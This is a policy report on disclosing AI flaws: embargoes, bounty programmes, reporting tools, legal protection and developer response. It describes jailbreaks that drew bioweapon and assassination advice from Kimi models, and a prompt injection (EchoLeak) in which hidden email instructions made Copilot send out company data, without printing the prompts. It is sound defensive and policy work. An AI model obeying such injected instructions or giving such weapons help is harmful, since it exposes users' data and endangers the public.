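Attackers would often find a software flaw anyway, because there is a constant supply of flaws and finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery. Publishing a flaw therefore gives them less new information. Shevlane and Dafoe reject one version of this argument, that another researcher will soon publish the same thing. They recommend asking what the whole field should do, because everyone in it could use that excuse. Developers who measure their models' risk only against rivals' models can excuse themselves in a similar way.

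Publishing a flaw most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves, a range of skill that Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone." Who falls in that zone depends on what the researcher releases. Almost anyone can copy a finished jailbreak prompt, but an account of the underlying weakness mainly helps people who can build their own attack from it. Leaving out the prompt therefore protects against amateurs more than against experts.

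Shevlane and Dafoe expect AI misuse to be harder to defend against than a software flaw because it often exploits ordinary social habits. They cite criminals who used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone. People recognise each other by voice, and no patch can change that. Software might detect the fake, but somebody would have to monitor calls, and it would sometimes flag real people. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research with potential for misuse will make security worse in a significant fraction of cases. They consider only security, so the other benefits of open research could still justify publication.

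Their conclusion doesn't transfer directly to jailbreaks, because they were writing about research that people could turn against society, such as a better text generator, rather than ways past a chatbot's safeguards. A company that hosts a model on its own computers can change the safeguards for every user at once, much as it would repair a website. But the harm from a jailbreak may happen somewhere the developer can't protect, such as a hospital's network. The factors they considered are therefore more useful here than their overall conclusion.

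### Four kinds of flaw

The answers are quite different for a narrow jailbreak, a universal jailbreak, a prompt injection and a flaw in an open-weight model:

| Flaw | Does a fix exist? | How fast can it spread? | Would attackers find the flaw anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow jailbreak of a hosted model | Usually a partial one, since the developer can block the technique | Immediately, to all users | Often |
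| Universal jailbreak of a hosted model | A partial one, though variations may still work | Immediately on one service, but each affected company has to act | It depends on how well protected the model is |
| Prompt injection in a product | None for the model itself, but the product can limit the damage | Immediately if the vendor controls the product; slowly if customers must change settings | Probably, because the class is well known |
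| Jailbreak of an open-weight model | None that reaches every copy | Only to people who install an update | They may not need it, because they can remove the refusals |

For a narrow jailbreak that gives attackers little new capability, the choice between publishing and holding back doesn't matter much. A short embargo gives the developer a chance to block the technique, and publishing afterwards helps other researchers spot a pattern. A long embargo would mostly delay research.

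The better a company's safeguards are, the stronger the case for withholding the details of a universal jailbreak that defeats them. Going by FAR.AI's leaderboard, an attacker can probably find a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 with little effort, while a published one for Claude Fable 5 could save months of expert work. The company's customers should still hear that someone has defeated the safeguards.

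The researcher may also need to tell several companies. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* introduces an interview in which Matt Fredrikson, the head of Gray Swan, discusses jailbreaks that people found on small open-weight models and that also worked on leading systems. Telling every affected company gives each a chance to respond, but each extra recipient makes a leak more likely, and the slowest company may want the embargo to last long after the others have finished.

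People exposed to prompt injection can often protect themselves. Suppose a researcher finds that a stranger's email can make an AI office assistant forward private files. The vendor needs two months to redesign the assistant, but customers could turn off automatic sending today. An immediate public warning that names the risky setting but omits the instructions hidden in the email would protect them without helping attackers much.

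Publishing a jailbreak for an open-weight model may help attackers very little if they can remove the model's refusals anyway. It helps them more if the jailbreak also works on closed models, or if they could use it against companies that have built products on the open model. Those companies can add their own filters if someone tells them what to filter.

Publishing a flaw doesn't guarantee that the developer will fix it in the next version. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that a publicly available jailbreak for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's predecessor worked on the new model without changes.

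### Transluce's disclosure rule

Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wrote similar considerations into its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of August 2026. It designed the policy to be consistent with AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. AEF-1 requires evaluators to publish and follow a policy on disclosing the vulnerabilities they find (Requirement 5.4). SecureBio also follows the standard.

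Transluce treats a reproducible flaw as a security vulnerability if it meets three conditions:

- The flaw is clearly defined, and there is wide agreement that it is undesirable.
- Malicious people could exploit it to cause concrete harm in the near term, and it would give them meaningful uplift.
- A specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

Transluce generally reports most traditional cybersecurity flaws to the developer before it publishes them. It does the same for a small minority of weaknesses in safeguards, such as universal jailbreaks and those that unlock dangerous cyber or biological capabilities. If the system is already available to the public, Transluce generally waits no longer than 60 days to publish, unless the developer is making a genuine effort to fix the problem and both sides agree to an extension. If the flaw may affect other systems, Transluce may also tell their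 developers and the platforms that host them.

Transluce calls most other problems behavioural flaws. These include flattery, manipulation, hate speech and poor responses to people with mental health problems. It decides case by case whether to give the developer advance notice, after considering whether a fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to complete it in time, and whether secrecy would help the public.

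The different treatment makes sense because keeping a behavioural flaw secret often protects nobody. If a chatbot encourages teenagers to stop eating, a criminal gains nothing from reading about it, but a parent who reads about it can choose another product. A 60-day embargo would leave more teenagers using the chatbot.

Classifying a jailbreak can be much harder. Under Transluce's second condition, the bypass that led to the suspension of Fable 5 would count as a security vulnerability on the US government's account, but probably not on Anthropic's, which is that weaker models could do the same tasks. When the parties disagree about uplift, a disclosure rule that depends on it cannot settle the case, but they can see from the rule what they need to measure.

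Transluce may also skip advance notice if a developer has repeatedly retaliated against good-faith researchers, or has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour (a promise not to punish such researchers). This gives companies a reason to treat researchers well. However, Gleave found that few leading developers have any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, so the exception could cover much of the industry. If Transluce used it for a dangerous flaw, the developer's users might be harmed because of a policy they didn't choose.

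### A severe flaw that nobody can fix

Suppose an evaluator finds a way to get reliable, detailed help with a biological weapon from an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. The flaw is as serious as any in Transluce's first category, but it fails the third condition because the developer can't fix the downloaded copies.

Read literally, Transluce's policy would then leave the flaw to case-by-case judgement, along with flattery and hate speech. The lack of a fix would even count against giving the developer advance notice, since the developer could not use the time for repairs. If that were the whole policy, it might lead to immediate publication of the flaw that most needs secrecy.

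An exception for hazardous information prevents this. Transluce may withhold details that would foreseeably cause more harm than benefit, particularly when they concern open-weight models or other systems that nobody can feasibly patch. It may also tell the developer more than it tells the public. Most likely, it would issue a general warning that leaves out the method, which seems right.

The policy still doesn't require Transluce to tell the developer about such a flaw, and it sets no date for reconsidering the secrecy. Both requirements would be useful. A developer that can't repair an existing model can remove dangerous material from the next model's training data or keep that model's weights private. Secrecy can also become pointless if attackers discover the technique or a better model makes it irrelevant. A review every six months would catch many such cases.

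It would be simpler to decide whether to tell the developer about a flaw separately from how much to tell the public and when. The first decision would depend on the flaw's severity, and the second on the prospects for a fix.

Whether a flaw is fixable also depends on what counts as a fix. By Anthropic's account, the classifier it added to Fable 5 nearly always blocks the technique in the Amazon report, but it did not remove whatever made the technique work. Most jailbreaks of hosted models are fixable if blocking them is enough, but hardly any are if the repair must be permanent. Transluce presumably counts blocking as a fix, since it lists universal jailbreaks among the flaws that can qualify.

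### Mindgard's report to Moonshot AI

In July 2026, the security testing company Mindgard jailbroke two models from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, and got them to give advice on making biological weapons and carrying out assassinations. *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026), a bdnews24.com article that draws on the BBC's reporting, reports that Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July and followed up a week later. Mindgard published its findings on 12 September, 47 days after the first email. It says Moonshot made contact only after the BBC asked Moonshot for comment in September.

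Moonshot told the BBC it welcomed outside scrutiny and was discussing the findings with Mindgard. It has also begun an internal review. In an email to Mindgard, it said its models had shown a "high refusal rate" for such requests in internal tests. That could well be true of direct requests without contradicting Mindgard's findings.

The findings show that the safeguards failed, but not how much harm could follow. Ghosh notes in *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* that the researchers did not establish whether the advice would work. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* argues more generally that confident nonsense does not make an attacker more capable. Mindgard sells security testing, so it benefits from publicity, but that is no reason to think it invented the result.

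Mindgard also believed that hackers could use a jailbroken Kimi K2.6 to run code on the computers behind it and connect to the internet, perhaps to attack others. This concern calls for different handling. If those computers belong to Moonshot, the company can protect everyone at once by restricting what the model does there, so an embargo suits this kind of flaw well.

An embargo is less useful for the biological advice, because Kimi is an open-weight model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) records that Moonshot planned to release K3's weights by 27 July, the day Mindgard sent its first email. Even an immediate reply would probably have come too late to change the first copies. To influence a release, researchers need access to the model some weeks beforehand.

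Mindgard's decision to publish looks reasonable after two emails and more than six weeks. Transluce's policy would also have allowed publication by then, because its 60 days are an upper limit. The case suggests that the prospect of bad publicity can get a developer's attention when a private report has not, although the developer may reply without fixing the flaw. This supports announcing that a flaw exists more than publishing the method, because a journalist can ask a company for comment without printing the jailbreak.

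### Pliny's unverified claim

In July 2026, the jailbreaker known as Pliny claimed to have a universal technique but decided to withhold it. The claim is unverified.

Keeping the technique from the public may have prevented a good deal of misuse if it works as claimed, but if it doesn't, developers could still respond to the announcement by looking for a flaw that isn't there. Outsiders cannot tell from an announcement alone whether the technique works, so an unverified claim should have little influence on anyone's estimate of how secure a model is.

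Someone who finds a flaw can prove it exists without publishing the method. A government institute or another trusted tester could choose a set of requests that the model should refuse, watch the finder try the technique on them, and publish the success rate. The tester should choose the requests because a finder could pick ones that make a narrow jailbreak look universal.

Finders who worry about credit can also publish a cryptographic hash of their method, a short code that is calculated from the full text but does not reveal it. If they release the text later, anyone can check that it produces the same code. This proves that the text existed on the earlier date, though not that the technique worked.

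### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The disagreement is partly about facts that nobody seems to have measured. People who favour early publication believe it makes developers act much faster and gives attackers little new information, while people who favour secrecy believe the reverse. Developers of hosted models could test both beliefs with records they already keep.

A developer could measure what attackers knew about a jailbreak before a researcher published it by searching its older records for the technique. An increase from 40 accounts a week before publication to 50 afterwards would mean that publication made little difference, while an increase from one to 200 would mean that it made a large one. The developer would have to exclude researchers and curious people who were only trying out what they had read, for example by counting only accounts whose users went on to seek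 serious harm.

Some of the necessary investigation is already happening. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes malicious operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas from fraud to biological misuse. For each case, a developer could record whether the attackers used a published jailbreak, adapted one, found their own or needed none. An attacker may not need a jailbreak. GNET, a research network that studies extremism and technology, described a test in which people played a lone attacker and relied only on conversation and persuasion.

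Time-to-fix is hard to define because blocking the exact prompt in a report may achieve very little. GNET points out that attackers continually adapt as developers patch vulnerabilities. Developers should therefore record when they received the report, when they blocked the reported technique, and when someone next got a close variation to work. A fix that takes five days but is bypassed by a variation two days later is less useful than one that takes 20 days and works for a year.

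Comparing how quickly developers fix published and private flaws could also mislead. Researchers tend to go public when a developer ignores them, so published flaws may take longer to fix even if publication speeds up the work. A fairer test would randomly assign low-severity flaws to a 30-day or a 90-day embargo. If developers fixed the first group in about 25 days and the second in about 80, that would show that the deadline affects how quickly they work. If both groups took about 25 days, longer embargoes would mostly delay publication.

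Nobody could responsibly run that experiment on a universal jailbreak for biological weapons. Results from minor flaws would show how quickly developers respond, but we might learn little from them about the few people who would attempt a biological attack.

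## Where flaws can be reported and what protects the reporter

A researcher who wants to tell a developer about a jailbreak before publishing it needs a channel that somebody reads and some assurance that the developer won't sue. In an August 2026 essay, Gleave and his co-author Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the nonprofit MATS, argued that researchers often have neither. They claimed that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete way to report jailbreaks. They also said that both companies' bounties for weapons-related jailbreaks require researchers to stay silent, while Anthropic's newer cyber programme does not. The companies' pages largely support these claims, although Anthropic is easier to reach than the essay suggests.

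### Programmes that accept jailbreaks

OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for reports of universal jailbreaks in biology. In July, OpenAI (2026) made its temporary bounty ongoing, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the top reward. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) sets out the rules of a similar scheme run through HackerOne. After the June suspension, Anthropic also invited security researchers to report cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. Its announcement doesn't include the terms of that programme, so the terms in the table come from Gleave and Barton-Cooper.

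| Channel | What it accepts | Who can use it | Top reward | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biological bounty | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biology challenge | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic's biological bounty | Universal jailbreaks that get detailed answers to set biology questions | Accepted applicants | $35,000 | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
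| Anthropic's cyber programme | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | None | Allowed once the finder and Anthropic agree on the timing |
| Anthropic's email addresses | Other jailbreaks and safety problems | Anyone | None offered | No terms specific to jailbreaks |

Both companies limit their paid bounty to biology, although Gleave and Barton-Cooper describe the two bounties as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Someone with a jailbreak for chemical weapons would have to report it through an unpaid route or hope for an exception.

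Anthropic gives accepted participants its list of harmful questions and free access to a version of its latest model with the same classifiers as the public one. Participants can submit a jailbreak at any time. Anthropic grades the answers for detail and accuracy against an internal rubric, and it alone decides the reward. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) set a stricter test in the spring, requiring a single prompt to get answers to all five questions in a new chat without triggering moderation, though OpenAI could give smaller awards for partial success.

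Only successful testers get paid, so the expected reward is smaller than the advertised one. If a tester's time is worth $100 an hour, $35,000 pays for 350 hours, but a tester who expects to succeed one time in ten could justify only 35. Anthropic also pays only for novel jailbreaks, so the second person to find one may get nothing.

### Non-disclosure agreements

The claim about silence is correct. People in Anthropic's biological bounty may say that the programme exists and that they take part in it. They need permission to reveal any jailbreak, the test questions, or details of the classifiers and models. OpenAI's confidentiality agreement for the GPT-5.5 round covered all prompts, replies, findings and communications.

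Some of this secrecy is easy to defend, because the test questions and the model's answers could be dangerous and details of the classifiers would help attackers. But this does not explain why a researcher needs permission to mention a flaw a year after it was fixed. Gleave and Barton-Cooper would keep harmful outputs and full prompts confidential but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. They would also let researchers inform governments and any other developer whose models have the same flaw.

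That last exception would matter if a participant in Anthropic's biological bounty found a technique that also worked on an OpenAI model. The agreement seems to require Anthropic's consent before the participant can tell OpenAI. But under its policy for ordinary software flaws, Anthropic promises never to restrict researchers from reporting similar flaws to other organisations, and it reportedly gives researchers in its cyber programme the same freedom.

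Gleave and Barton-Cooper attribute the difference between Anthropic's two jailbreak programmes to outside pressure, since after June the company had good reason to show that it could handle cyber jailbreaks openly. Another possible reason is that a leaked biological jailbreak could do more harm than a leaked cyber one. That would justify a longer embargo on biological jailbreaks, but it is a weak reason for an indefinite one.

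Strict terms may also deter the people a developer most wants to hear from. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign such an agreement just to tell a company what is wrong with its product. Some users of the discussion site Hacker News made similar complaints about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 round, and one said they were very interested in the subject but the agreement was too much to ask. A few comments cannot show how many skilled testers stay away, but OpenAI and Anthropic could find out by asking accepted applicants who never sign why they didn't.

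### Reporting without joining a programme

Gleave and Barton-Cooper go too far, in Anthropic's case, when they say that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere safe to report a biological jailbreak. The May 2026 policy for Anthropic's software bounty puts jailbreaks out of scope but asks people to email them to the company. An older Anthropic disclosure policy makes the same request but gives a different address. In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), the company also said it was accepting reports of universal jailbreaks related to biological threats.

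But an email address is a much weaker channel than a programme. The software bounty policy promises a reply within three business days, but it is unclear whether that applies to out-of-scope reports. Gleave and Barton-Cooper say they have needed personal contacts at developers to bring findings to the right team's attention, and most researchers have no such contacts.

In March 2026, OpenAI launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for misuse and safety problems that may not count as security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). Jailbreaks are also out of scope in this program. However, OpenAI may still reward a flaw outside its listed categories if it leads directly to user harm and has a specific fix, so a serious jailbreak might qualify, though not one that only makes the model rude.

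Prompt injection has a clearer reporting route. OpenAI accepts reports of attacks that make an agent take a harmful action or leak a user's sensitive information, if the attacks work at least half the time. SecurityWeek lists the Atlas browser and the programming tool Codex among the products covered.

OpenAI's 50% rule saves staff from investigating results they cannot reproduce, but it may exclude dangerous attacks. An attacker who emails 1,000 people with an injection that works 20% of the time would hijack about 200 of their assistants. OpenAI could accept less reliable attacks if the reporter supplied a record of enough attempts to establish the success rate.

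OpenAI pays far more for flaws in ordinary software. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that exceptional critical findings have been eligible since November for a base reward of up to $100,000, which bonuses can raise to $172,000. That is more than three times the reward for a universal biological jailbreak, probably because software flaws are much easier to confirm and repair. An old version of OpenAI's rules on the bounty platform Bugcrowd excluded model safety issues because they were not discrete bugs that anyone could fix directly. The biological bounty avoids part of this problem by defining success in advance with a fixed set of questions.

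### Google, SpaceXAI and Meta

Gleave and Barton-Cooper report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have. However, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), who audit reporting systems in *FLARE-AI*, note that Google's bounty for its AI products covers three of the four kinds of prompt attack Google defines. Google sends reports about forbidden content elsewhere.

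Google prefers that people report jailbreaks through the tools built into its products because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Gleave and Barton-Cooper reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. Even a partial fix like this can protect people while research continues.

They also tried Google's reporting tools. A user can mark a reply as unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement and cannot follow what happens next. A second form is for reporting illegal content, and Google says that completing it does not guarantee action. Neither tool has a field for describing the jailbreak, so an engineer would see the bad answer without learning how the user got it. Google's argument may justify not paying for each jailbreak, but it does not justify leaving out that field.

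SpaceXAI asks people to email it about problems with its models. In October 2025, when the company was still called xAI, Barton-Cooper used that address to report a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots of several very harmful replies, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on making a chemical weapon. Ten months later he had received only an automated response.

This is one researcher's account of one report, and the company may have acted on it without replying. But the reporter could not tell whether the flaw was still open, which he would need to know before deciding what to publish. A short reply confirming that someone had reproduced the jailbreak would have taken the company very little effort.

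Gleave and Barton-Cooper suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain some of the silence. If a developer acknowledges a jailbreak, a victim's lawyers could later use the acknowledgment as evidence that the developer knew of the danger and was negligent. This incentive is real, but Gleave and Barton-Cooper have no direct evidence that it led any company to ignore a report. Ignoring a report may not help much in court, since the researcher would still have a copy of the email.

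Researchers can also report flaws to organisations that don't make the models and can't repair them. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gray Swan is offering $300,000 in prizes for new ways to jailbreak leading companies' models. The bug bounty operator 0DIN takes reports about any company's system.

### The 2025 proposals

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), now part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has been a neutral intermediary for software security since 1988. It takes reports of software flaws, contacts the affected companies and arranges publication. In March 2025, Shayne Longpre and 33 co-authors proposed something similar for AI. Longpre and co-author Appel summarise the plan in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*.

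Their first proposal is a standard report that would identify the system and the time of the test, explain how to reproduce the flaw, and name the policy it violates. For flaws in a model's output, they also recommend reporting how often the bad output appears. A developer could then compare an injection that works 20% of the time with one that works 60%, instead of automatically rejecting the first.

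They also want each developer to run a reporting programme that covers safety problems as well as security flaws, accepts anonymous reports and lets people track the fix for a flaw they reported. A separate Disclosure Coordination Center would pass reports to everyone affected, including companies that have built products on a vulnerable model. For sensitive flaws, it would also set the embargo and handle requests to extend it.

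The co-authors include people affiliated with Google, Microsoft, HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which suggests that the plan has some support within the industry. However, HackerOne and Bugcrowd sell the kind of reporting service it recommends.

Gleave and Barton-Cooper propose a more powerful central body that would also grade each jailbreak against a shared rubric, pay finders from a fund supplied by developers, and publish statistics on repair times. Independent grading would make it harder for developers to play down their own flaws. But developers could pressure a body they fund to grade leniently, so it would need some protection against their withdrawing the money.

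### FLARE-AI

FLARE-AI, a free, open-source reporting tool, is the first attempt to build part of this system. Before designing it, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, CERT/CC and several databases of AI incidents. Only three allowed anonymous reports. Nine allowed public disclosure, and eight had some way to coordinate with other organisations. The forms ranged from seven to 53 fields.

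Most reporting forms asked for a model's name but did not systematically ask for its version or how the person had accessed it. Without these details, a developer may be unable to reproduce a jailbreak, because the same model may have different safeguards on a website and inside another company's product. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the finder had published the flaw or was about to, although recipients said they needed this information to decide which reports to handle first.

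Between June and August 2025, the team also consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while people who receive the reports wanted enough detail to act. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had found.

Suppose a researcher has a jailbreak that works on assistants from three companies. Longpre and colleagues describe the first three steps below. The rest come from Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

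1. The researcher answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material.
2. FLARE-AI then shows only the questions that apply. Six fields are compulsory, and a detailed report can have up to 30.
3. The tool produces a file that other organisations' software can read, and suggests recipients based on the systems named. The researcher chooses among them.
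4. If the researcher chooses CERT/CC, the report goes into VINCE, the centre's system for coordinating repairs. Specialists in software and AI security review it.
5. If they think it is warranted, they contact the three developers and other companies whose products may share the flaw, and arrange disclosure.
6. They can give the flaw a CVE number, the standard label for a publicly known software flaw, and publish a note about it.

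The researcher fills in one form instead of three. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more. Many people would probably stop after the first report.

However, most of this path was not yet in use when the team released the tool on 1 July 2026. Zhu and colleagues called it a demonstration and said that it delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them, which they did not name. For the rest, it produced a list of recipients and a file for the reporter to send. Carnegie Mellon University describes VINCE as one of the connected pathways, but gives no example of a report sent through it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design, but their security teams do not necessarily receive the tool's reports.

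The last step may also be awkward for jailbreaks, because CVE numbers work best when a flaw belongs to an identifiable version of a program. Longpre and colleagues point out that users often can't see which version of a hosted model they are using, and may be unable to reproduce a flaw after the developer changes something. A note giving the date, the product and the measured success rate would be more useful than a version number that users can't check.

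A central collection of unrepaired jailbreaks would attract attackers. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not storing reports, but each recipient still holds a copy. The team has not yet measured whether the tool increases the number of reports or speeds up repairs.

### Protection from legal action

Testing a model for jailbreaks usually means asking it for things its terms of use forbid. Longpre and Appel add that terms against reverse engineering or automated data collection can deter people from looking for flaws if those terms are read broadly.

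According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, the US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would no longer bring charges for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The policy concerns federal prosecutions, so it does not stop a company from suing a researcher or closing their account. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, told CyberScoop that the policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research. It suits someone probing an agent for a security hole better than someone testing whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice.

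HackerOne has since written a safe harbour for AI research that companies can adopt. Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* reports that companies that adopt it promise to treat good-faith testing as authorised, take no legal action over it, and make limited exceptions to restrictive terms of service. They also promise to support researchers if someone else brings a claim.

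The promise covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls. If an airline adopts it for a chatbot that runs on another developer's model, the developer is not bound by it and could still close the account of a researcher who jailbreaks the chatbot. Researchers therefore need to know who supplies the model before they test it, but customers often cannot tell.

Under its own safe harbour, Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its policy, but it reserves the sole right to decide what counts as good faith. The policy does not mention keeping the researcher's account open. It also puts jailbreaks out of scope while inviting people to report them, so researchers cannot be sure that the promise covers the testing needed to find one. Anthropic could remove that doubt by adding a sentence to the policy stating whether such testing is covered.

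Longpre and Appel would make the promise depend less on the company's opinion. Developers would publish rules for testing and take no legal action without evidence that the researcher had broken them. A researcher who kept good records would then have a fairly reliable defence.

However, no company can waive criminal law. Longpre and colleagues warn that if a model has produced child sexual abuse material, possessing or submitting the evidence may be a crime. Few of the forms they examined gave guidance on this. FLARE-AI begins with a question about such material, so that it can direct the reporter to the proper authorities without accepting the evidence.

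### Duties to report

The legal duties that Longpre and colleagues describe fall on organisations, not on outside researchers. US civilian agencies and federal IT contractors must have a policy for receiving vulnerability reports. In the European Union, the NIS 2 Directive requires operators of critical infrastructure to have a disclosure process, and the Cyber Resilience Act places a similar duty on software manufacturers. These rules grew out of software security, and it is unclear how far they cover a jailbreak that involves no faulty code.

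The US executive order of 2 June 2026 includes an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. Carnegie Mellon University expects CERT/CC and FLARE-AI to be part of the reporting chain around it. But the clearinghouse's description leaves unclear whether it covers flaws in AI systems, flaws that AI finds in other software, or both. If it covers only flaws that AI finds in other software, it could help a hospital repair its network faster without giving anyone a better place to report a jailbreak.

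Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A separate duty to report incidents involving high-risk systems will begin when the rules for those systems apply. FLARE-AI does not produce reports in the form regulators require, so a company could not rely on it to meet either duty. These duties may also not cover the most useful warnings. If the law covers only events that have already caused serious harm, a company that received a working jailbreak for chemical weapons, as xAI did from Barton-Cooper, would not have to tell a regulator until somebody used it.

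## What developers do once a flaw is known

A developer that receives a report has to confirm that the flaw is real, limit the damage while engineers work on a fix, and check that the fix causes no new problems. How much of this is possible depends on the kind of flaw and on who controls the copies of the model.

### From report to closure

Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) defines incident response as the coordinated work of containing an incident, reducing its effects and recovering from it. The brief does not set out a procedure for a single flaw, but a careful developer would go through roughly these steps:

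1. Reproduce the flaw on the same product with the same safeguards. An attack that works 20% of the time will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so a few failures are no reason to close the report.
2. Grade it. Microsoft (2025) counts a prompt injection as a vulnerability only if it affects security, for instance by leaking data or making an assistant do something its user did not intend. A hidden instruction that only makes a summary more cheerful would not qualify.
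3. Contain it. The company can block the reported technique, switch off a feature or close the accounts that are abusing it, even before engineers understand the cause.
4. Fix it by retraining a classifier or the model, or by changing the software around the model.
5. Test the fix against the original attack, new variations and a large sample of harmless requests. To be 95% confident that an attack now works less than 1% of the time, testers need about 300 independent failures in a row.
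6. Tell others who may have the same flaw, including companies that have built products on the model.

Testers also need to know why an attack has stopped working. Microsoft says that in multiple cases nobody could reproduce behaviours previously reported in Copilot, its AI assistant. That is encouraging, but if an unrelated update disrupted an attack, a later update could make it work again.

The developer's technical, legal and security teams usually lead the response, sometimes with help from outside investigators or government agencies. The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to prepare for emergencies by writing playbooks and practising how to pass urgent problems to senior staff. It also warns that a company that can receive reports may not have the staff to act on them.

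In March 2025, the Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. They may use what they learn only for safety and security, such as improving safeguards or preparing for incidents. The Forum says this has led to concrete improvements at member companies, but its brief gives no examples. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found it unclear how companies were using the agreement.

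The Forum tested the arrangement with Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and is working to add other developers. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI would therefore have to learn outside the arrangement about a jailbreak that also works on their models, as would a small firm that has built a chatbot on a member's model.

### Blocking a family of jailbreaks

Because attackers can reword a blocked prompt, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested whether a developer could block a whole family of jailbreaks after seeing one example. Their best method had three steps:

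1. Take one successful jailbreak of a given type.
2. Have a language model write up to 1,000 similar attempts, aimed at other harmful requests.
3. Train an input classifier on these attempts together with harmless requests.

They tried this with six types of jailbreak on three models. After the classifier had learned from one example of each type, the success rate of new attacks of the same types fell by an average of 99.6%. For unseen variations of those types, it fell by 93.6%.

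Adding the machine-written examples lowered the average success rate across both sets of attacks from 12% to about 1.3%. A filter built from text patterns also worked well against repeats of the same attacks, but its effectiveness dropped more against variations.

These reductions can matter a great deal when a developer also bans accounts. If a jailbreak originally works half the time, an attacker needs two attempts on average. After a 93.6% reduction, a variation works 3.2% of the time and takes about 31 attempts. If one failure in ten leads to a ban, the attacker has about a 4% chance of making 30 failed attempts on one account without being banned.

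The new classifier blocked few extra harmless requests in testing. However, Peng and colleagues drew the harmless requests for training and testing from the same collection, so the classifier may have adapted to that collection and might block more harmless requests from other sources. They also assumed that the developer could recognise a successful jailbreak soon after it happened. A careful attacker who keeps a jailbreak private and uses it only a few times may never give the developer an example to learn from.

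Peng and colleagues accept that rapid response may be inadequate if a single answer can cause substantial harm. Rapid response suits fraud, where the developer can stop a method after ten victims, before it reaches 10,000. It is much less suitable for biological weapons, because the developer cannot take back an answer that an attacker has saved.

Anthropic's classifier fix for Fable 5 in June 2026 showed that a company can block a known technique within weeks. However, Anthropic did not publish a success rate for variations, which were harder to block in the 2024 study.

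A developer can sometimes remove a weakness that several jailbreaks share. Anthropic did this when it replaced its separate input and output classifiers with one that reads the whole exchange. This was a broader fix than training the old classifiers on each new jailbreak, but it required a redesign.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Prompt injections can require repairs in several parts of a product. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant in Microsoft's office software, can search its user's emails and files. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that researchers at the start-up Aim Security spent about three months studying how it worked. In January 2025, they found that an outsider could steal company data by emailing an employee. When Copilot read the email, hidden instructions could make it collect internal information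 and send it out, without the employee clicking on anything. Aim called the flaw EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft's Security Response Center.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | Aim finds the flaw and reports it privately |
| 9 April | Microsoft reserves a CVE number, CVE-2025-32711 |
| April | Microsoft attempts a first fix |
| May | Microsoft finds further problems around the flaw and applies a fix on its own servers |
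| 11 June | Microsoft publishes an advisory and Aim publishes its research |

SecurityWeek reports that Microsoft called the flaw critical but told customers they did not need to act, since it had fixed the service on its own servers. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in a real attack. The US agency CISA also recorded no exploitation. Attacks of this kind are hard to rule out completely, because Copilot could hide the source of its instructions from the user.

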